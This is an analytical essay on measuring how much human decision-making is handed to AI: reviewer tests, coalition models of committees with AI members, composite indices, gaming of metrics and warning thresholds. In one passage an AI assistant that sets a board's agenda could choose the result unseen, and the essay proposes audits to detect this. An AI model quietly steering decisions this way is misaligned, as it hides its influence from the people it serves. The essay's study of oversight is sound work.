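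Seeded-error tests measure what people could catch. Chan and colleagues note that controlled experiments don't quite measure how much oversight a company achieves, because it can have capable reviewers but give them no time to review. That is a good reason to publish review times and test scores together.

Outsiders currently see only what companies choose to release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases "patchy" in its report *When AI Builds AI*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on AI-led research, oversight of agents and use of computing power, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

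An early outside check had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, see a great deal and publish its main conclusions about risk. But the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through the project. Commercial secrecy is a reasonable justification for hiding research methods, but publishing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch seems less likely to help a competitor.

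### Counting who could win a vote

Seeded-error tests examine one reviewer at a time, but groups make many important decisions. Moon and Boudreaux model these decisions with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a matter by agreeing. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Their RAND model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

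For example, a committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, since there are ten ways to choose three of its members. If AI systems take over some of the seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but their members change.

| AI members | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
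| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three people can still win without AI support, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the people need at least one AI to win, while the AIs can win on their own. The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so their size alone would not show this change. Their size does change if two people leave and nobody replaces them, which leaves three minimal coalitions of two members each.

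Moon and Boudreaux call losing human seats "disenfranchisement" and adding AI seats "AI enfranchisement." They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. On this committee, requiring at least one person in every winning group would allow up to two AI members, while requiring a human majority in every winning group would allow only one.

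In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A dictator, human or AI, fits this description. A jury that must be unanimous also fits if the model is applied to the jury alone, because its only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors. The number of coalitions therefore means little unless we also know their size, their members and the range of matters they control.

### Who chooses the options

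AI can also gain control without a vote, by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. If an AI system cuts 40 job applicants to three and a panel of five people picks one, all ten minimal coalitions contain only people. But the AI has already rejected 37 applicants, perhaps including the one the panel would have hired.

Even the order of voting can decide the outcome. Suppose a health board of five people has money for a scanner, a clinic or more nurses. Two members rank the scanner first, the clinic second and nurses third. Two rank the clinic first, nurses second and the scanner third. The fifth ranks nurses first, the scanner second and the clinic third. If the board votes on two options at a time, the scanner beats the clinic three to two, the clinic beats nurses four to one, and nurses beat the scanner three to two.

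Suppose a board is choosing between a clinic, nurses and a scanner, and it votes on two options before putting the winner against the third. If it starts with the clinic and nurses, the scanner wins. If it starts with the scanner and the clinic, nurses win, and if it starts with nurses and the scanner, the clinic wins. An AI assistant that draws up the agenda could therefore choose the result without having a vote, and a count of who sits on the board would show complete human control. To detect this, an auditor would need a record of the options that the AI removed and the order in which it presented the rest. Auditors could also occasionally put back an option that the AI removed and see whether the board chooses it.

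### What the coalition count takes for granted

The count treats every person on a committee as an independent decision-maker. Suppose a committee has four people and one AI, and two of the people always vote the way the AI recommends. According to the table, people can win without the AI in four ways. In practice, the AI's recommendation always wins because it gets at least three of the five votes. Planted bad proposals could reveal this, because the two members would vote for any that the AI recommended.

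The count also doesn't reflect whether members tend to agree. Suppose a committee has two AI members that are copies of the same model and always vote alike, and three people who vote independently and are equally likely to go either way. The AIs lose only when all three people oppose them, which happens one time in eight, so they are on the winning side 87.5% of the time. If all five members voted independently with even odds, each would be on the winning side only about 69% of the time, even though the minimal coalitions are the same in both cases.

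An all-human coalition isn't necessarily good for everyone else. Three directors can agree to replace the whole customer service department with AI, for example. The model measures whether people hold the power to decide, but not whether they use it to keep decisions in human hands. It also needs a known set of members and a rule for combining their votes, as in courts, boards and parliaments. Nobody votes on how much of a country's news, hiring or lending AI should handle, because that delegation happens through thousands of separate choices.

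If an elected council appoints the committee and can dismiss its members, even a committee of five AIs can be reversed, as long as the councillors still understand its work well enough to know when to step in. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human share of decisive coalitions over time. For this committee, that would mean counting the coalitions on the council. The council could also occasionally have people decide some of the same cases without AI, to check that they could take the decisions back.

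## Combining the indicators into one index

A minister or newspaper editor who wants to know how much thinking society has handed to AI is unlikely to read eight sets of figures. A single number would be much easier to follow. Statisticians call a number that combines several measures a composite indicator. One example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

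In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index that tracks how AI shifts power between groups such as technology companies and the public. They argue that the Human Development Index got policymakers to look beyond economic growth, and that a single figure can attract press coverage and show where to intervene. They have worked out the concept but not calculated any values, and recommend that a panel of experts decide what the index should contain through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews. They list treating power as one number among the common mistakes in measuring it, and hope to avoid this by covering several dimensions of power.

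The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Of its ten steps, the ones that most affect the result are choosing, rescaling, weighting and adding up the indicators. Another step is to test how much the result depends on those choices.

### A worked example

The OECD advises people building an index to start from what they want to measure, not from the data available. An index of offloading therefore needs at least one indicator each for how much of the work AI does, how much people still decide, and how well they would manage without AI. The example below uses AI's share of output, the weakness of human review, and the loss of unaided skill.

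Rescaling puts them all on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most dependence on AI. AI's share of output is already a fraction. Weakness of review can be the fraction of planted errors that reviewers miss. Loss of skill is a gap in test points, so it needs a conversion:

**rescaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)**

On a scale where no loss is 0 and a 30-point loss is 1, a 6-point loss becomes 0.20 and a 4.5-point loss becomes 0.15. The index is the weighted average of the rescaled indicators.

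| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Loss of unaided skill | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Weakness of review | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Index with equal weights** | **0.33** | **0.42** |
| **Index with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1** | **0.24** | **0.23** |

Consider a period in which AI's share of output doubles, people recover a little unaided skill, and review stays as weak as before. An index that weights the three indicators equally could rise by a quarter, while one that puts most of the weight on skill could fall slightly. One newspaper could then correctly calculate that society had become much more dependent on AI, and another that it had become a little less dependent, because they used different weights.

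Both sets of weights are defensible. Someone who worries mainly about whether people could take the work back has good reason to put most of the weight on skill. Someone who fears, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that firms and states will stop needing people might put most of it on AI's share of output. The OECD describes weights as value judgements whatever method produces them, and points out that equal weights are a choice too. More data wouldn't settle which weights to use, because the two people disagree about what is important.

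A sensitivity test shows how much the weights matter. AI's share rises by 0.30 and the loss of skill falls by 0.05, so the index falls only if loss of skill has more than six times the weight of AI's share. With randomly drawn weights, the index would rise about six times in seven. A rise is therefore the more robust result, but it may not be the right one for someone who cares mostly about skill.

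The fall from 0.24 to 0.23 is also too small to measure. If researchers test 700 AI users and 700 non-users each year, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the change in skill loss is about 3 points, or 0.10 on the rescaled measure. With a weight of 0.8, that becomes a margin of 0.08 on the index, which fell by only 0.01.

The maximum loss chosen for the rescaling acts as a hidden weight. If the builders had set it at 10 points instead of 30, the same test results would have become 0.60 and 0.45, and skill would have had three times the effect on the index even with the same explicit weights.

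Adding also lets a good score cancel a bad one. With equal weights, a country where AI does 10% of the work, reviewers miss nothing and people have lost nearly all their skill (0.90) would score 0.33, the same as the country in the table's first year. Builders who want to limit this can multiply the values and take a root, as the OECD suggests. This method penalises low scores, so it works only if a low score is bad. On the scale used here, a country where nobody had lost any skill would score zero even if AI did all the work and nobody checked it. The builders would have to reverse the scales so that 1 meant people had kept everything. The values in the table would then become 0.70, 0.80 and 0.50 in the first year and 0.40, 0.85 and 0.50 later, and the index of what people keep would fall from 0.65 to 0.55.

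### Overlaps and gaps

Several of the available indicators measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the builders add the share of work hours spent with AI, which also rises from 0.30 to 0.60. With four equal weights, the index now rises by 0.14 instead of 0.08, although nothing else about the country has changed. An index with six measures of AI use, two of skill and one of review would mostly be an index of AI use. Averaging the indicators within each of the three quantities first, and then averaging the three results, largely fixes this.

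Correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. The OECD gives the example of a 2003 index in which the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88. Whoever builds the index still has to judge whether the two indicators measure the same thing.

The indicators are also updated at different intervals. OpenAI publishes usage figures monthly, the best American survey of work hours runs quarterly, and PISA now runs every four years. A monthly index would have to repeat the last PISA score until the next one came out. If the loss of skill rose from 0.15 to 0.35 between 2025 and 2029, the index would show none of that rise until the OECD published its results, then jump by 0.07 in a single month. Until then, every movement in the index would come from the faster indicators, which mostly track AI use. The index's builders could draw a straight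 line between two test rounds, but only after the second, so they would have to revise several years of published values.

Missing data are a harder problem. If the country in the example stopped publishing its review tests in its second year, and the index averaged the remaining indicators, its score would improve from 0.42 to 0.38 because the test was gone. If it stopped testing skills instead, its score would rise to 0.55. Filling the gap with an average from other countries assumes that the country is typical, but a government that doesn't test its reviewers may have the weakest review. The OECD notes that no statistical test can detect whether data are missing for this kind of reason, and quotes two statisticians who called filling in missing values "both seductive and dangerous".

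### An index that already exists

thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve* is a public index that runs from 0 to 100. It stood at 45.8 in the second quarter of 2026, up 8.1 points since 2025. It is a weighted average of nine areas: content moderation, algorithmic trading, software development, customer support, lending, medical diagnosis, legal work, recruitment and education. The project publishes its data, formulas and weights, and when it changes its sources or rules it recalculates earlier values and keeps the old ones on file. Those are good habits.

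The meaning of the 45.8 is less clear. One description of the project, thinkwright's *Delegation Curve*, presents the score as the percentage of consequential decisions that AI makes. The main project page calls it an estimate of "AI influence and delegated workflow share" and warns readers not to take it as a percentage of human decisions. The warning is justified because the inputs include surveys of AI adoption and the number of medical AI products that US regulators have cleared, and a hospital could buy a cleared product without ever using it.

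The nine areas cover very different kinds of delegation. The index can rise because a social network's software blocks more spam, which few people would mind. The project's description of the areas includes no test of what people can do without AI, so a society that had lost its skills would score the same as one that had kept them all.

The project also labels scores below 40 "nominal", scores from 40 to just under 75 "elevated", and scores of 75 or more "autonomous". In the current series, the index rose from 37.7 to 45.8, so its label has changed from "nominal" to "elevated" since 2025. But no evidence ties any change in society to a score of 40, and slightly different weights could have shifted the date the index reached 40 by a year.

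### When people aim at the number

When an employer or government sets a target for an indicator, people find ways to hit it, and the indicator becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, describes a case at Amazon, where staff reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use. Amazon had told them that the figures wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were looking anyway. At Meta, an employee ranked about 85,000 colleagues by AI use, which totalled more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. According to Fortune (2026), both companies dropped the tracking. DORA, a research programme on software development, cites reports of developers who ran agents on nonsense projects to keep their usage above the company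 average.

Those employees exaggerated their AI use because their employers wanted more of it. A public indicator of over-reliance would encourage people to understate their use instead. Programmers could switch off the signature that marks an agent's commits. Office staff could switch from the company's chatbot to one on their own phones, which wouldn't appear in the employer's logs. The measured share of AI work would fall even though people handed over as much thinking as before, and researchers would lose a record that had been fairly accurate.

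A target for the override rate could lead to more wrong pensions. Ines and Tom each review 5,000 pension recommendations a year and change 100, which corrects every error in her cases but only a fifth of the 500 in his. Suppose the agency, worried about rubber-stamping, requires everyone to change at least 5%, or 250 cases. Ines has no errors left to find, so she has to change 150 correct pensions. Tom could meet the target by reading more carefully, but changing 150 more at random would be quicker. If those were all correct, his wrong pensions would rise from 400 to 550, and hers from none to 150, while both override rates rose from 2% to 5%.

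Some measures are harder to game. If the agency scored officials on the share of planted errors they caught, minus the share of correct recommendations they changed, random changes would gain them nothing on average, and the easiest way to score well would be to read the files. This works only while officials can't recognise the planted cases, so the testers would have to keep inventing new ones. Officials would also have less reason to manipulate their own numbers if an outside body collected the figures and published them for whole offices. PISA is already partly protected because its scores don't affect pupils' grades.

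### A dashboard of separate measures

The alternative to an index is a dashboard, which shows several measures side by side without combining them. One example is Storm's website *Tracking AI Influence*, which gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social systems, along with recent news. The argument about gradual disempowerment motivates the site. Because it tracks AI's influence, it is better suited to showing how much AI does than what people could still do alone.

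A dashboard would report the worked example in one sentence: AI's share of output doubled, unaided skill recovered slightly if at all, and review is still weak. That is nearly as short as an index, and a minister can see from it which problem to work on. Readers can quote whichever line of a dashboard suits them, but they can also choose the weights of an index to suit them, and that choice is harder to see. The OECD says that builders should be able to break an index down into its components, and for offloading the components are more useful than the total.

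The dashboard should be small, because an institution that has to report twenty measures will probably report most of them badly. The set below measures each of the three quantities at least twice, using methods that fail in different ways.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Main failure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours spent using AI, and hours saved | Representative survey of workers | Quarterly | Barely registers agents that work unattended | AI's share of the work |
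| AI share of newly published text, weighted by readers | Detectors run on a random sample of pages, plus traffic data | Quarterly | Detector errors drift as human and AI styles change | AI's share of the work |
| Share of one kind of task that users hand over outright, across all of a company's products | AI companies' logs | Quarterly | The company controls the sample and the classifier | AI's share of the work, and partly who decides |
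| Share of decisions, and of the money in them, that AI recommends or settles | Institutions' own software records | Yearly | A signature doesn't prove that a person decided | Who decides |
| Planted errors caught, minus correct recommendations changed | Outside auditors | Twice a year | Covers only errors with a clear right answer | Who decides |
| Unaided test of the same random sample of adults | National statistics office | Yearly | Light users of AI differ from heavy users in other ways | Unaided ability |
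| Results of work done without AI | Professional registers, such as Norway's for colonoscopy | Yearly | Professionals may choose which cases to do without AI | Unaided ability |
| Reading and mathematics scores at age 15 | PISA | Every four years | Arrives late, and many other things affect it | Unaided ability |

Only the survey of workers and PISA exist in this form today. Companies and institutions already hold much of the data for the third and fourth rows but would have to publish it. Adding the AI box to the colonoscopy register's form would probably be the cheapest improvement in the table. The test of adults would be the most expensive but also the most important, since nothing else would show a general loss of skill within a year or two. Similarly, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds that global public data can show how fast AI's economic role is growing, but that measuring the share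 of AI-assisted decisions that people review, the override rate and the rate at which institutions reverse automated decisions still requires data from each sector.

The set leaves out counts of AI systems in public registers and of invented court citations, because both depend heavily on how hard people search. It also leaves out people's ratings of how dependent they feel.

A newer measure might eventually replace the survey of hours. *Offloading Score* (2026) breaks a person's work into steps, estimates how many they would have needed without AI, and calculates the fraction saved. Someone who takes 8 steps with AI instead of 20 without it scores 0.6. A separate scale records how closely the person engages with the AI's output, which a count of hours can't do. But the score depends on an estimate of the steps needed without AI, and it counts every step equally, whether the step settles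 an essay's argument or fixes a comma.

### Warning thresholds

Many people want a dashboard to include a threshold beyond which a government must act. Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation based on what each high-stakes area needs to be legitimate and reversible. They suggest that the US standards agency, NIST, could measure the share of humans in decision-making groups alongside an AI system's reliability and security. Governments can set such minimums without knowing the level at which disaster starts. For example, a country can require a person on every parole board because prisoners deserve to have a human help decide their case. But an institution can comply by appointing someone who signs everything, so the rule also needs a test of whether that person catches planted errors.

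A threshold meant to mark a point of no return needs much more evidence. *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves finding such points to later research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods similar to forecasting from past trends might detect a loss of control before the worst effects. Forecasting works well when the future resembles the past, but that resemblance ends at a tipping point, and no society has gone through this one.

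Two recent models try to locate the tipping point with theory. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put a number on it. In their model, skill and delegation each run from 0 to 1, and skill changes like this:

**change in skill = α × (skill + 0.01) × (1 − skill) × (1 − delegation) − β × skill × delegation**

The terms before −β describe learning, which takes practice and some existing skill to build on. The rest describes forgetting, which gets faster as people delegate more, and they do so when the AI is better than they are. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who stops delegating relearns at a rate of 0.255α. Someone whose skill has fallen to zero relearns at only 0.01α, about 25 times more slowly, so a collapse in the model is almost permanent.

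In the simulations, people's skill stays above 0.80 as long as the AI's ability is below 0.80 of an expert's. Skill settles at 0.59 when the AI's ability is 0.85, at 0.16 when it is 0.90, and at 0.05 when it is 0.95. The steepest fall comes when the AI's ability is about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions.

This threshold would make a poor warning. Park and colleagues measure the AI's ability by its scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law, divided by expert human scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so AI has been past the threshold for more than three years. The model could still be right, because it predicts where skill eventually settles and not when, but the threshold doesn't help a government decide when to act. The evidence for the model is also thin. Park and colleagues set the speed of forgetting separately for four fields, using one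 result from each, and concede that a single result can't test the model. One of those results comes from the Turkish school experiment, in which students with ChatGPT learned less than others, which is different from forgetting. The model fits PISA mathematics scores well, but there it uses the spread of the internet and smartphones in place of AI.

Acemoglu et al. (2026) reach a related conclusion with an economic model in which people who learn things for themselves also add to a shared stock of general knowledge. When AI advice becomes accurate enough, and people's effort responds strongly enough, they stop learning and the shared stock eventually disappears. MIT's summary describes a "sweet spot", in which moderately accurate AI leaves society better off and very accurate AI leaves it worse off. The model doesn't show how accurate is too accurate in practice. Both models suggest that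 improvements in AI can increase the danger even after adoption levels off, which is a reason to keep testing people's skills.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux puts more weight on trends than on any single level, and describes plans for "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making. A trend can trigger a warning even if the danger threshold is unknown, provided the change is larger than the measurement error. If auditors plant 1,000 errors in an office's work in each of two audits and the share caught drops from 80% to 75%, the margin of error on the change is under 4 points, so the drop is probably real and worth investigating. A decline of a point or two a year could go unnoticed if auditors compare only consecutive results, so they should also compare each result with the first.

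Institutions can set another kind of threshold by working out what it would take for people to make the decisions again. The social security agency has ten officials who each review 5,000 disability pensions a year. If deciding a claim without the software takes two hours, all 50,000 would take 100,000 hours, the work of about 63 full-time officials. The agency may not need to employ that many now, but if a fifth of claimants couldn't wait while it trained more staff, it would need 13 people who could decide claims by hand. With ten, it is already below the threshold, no matter how many planted errors they catch.
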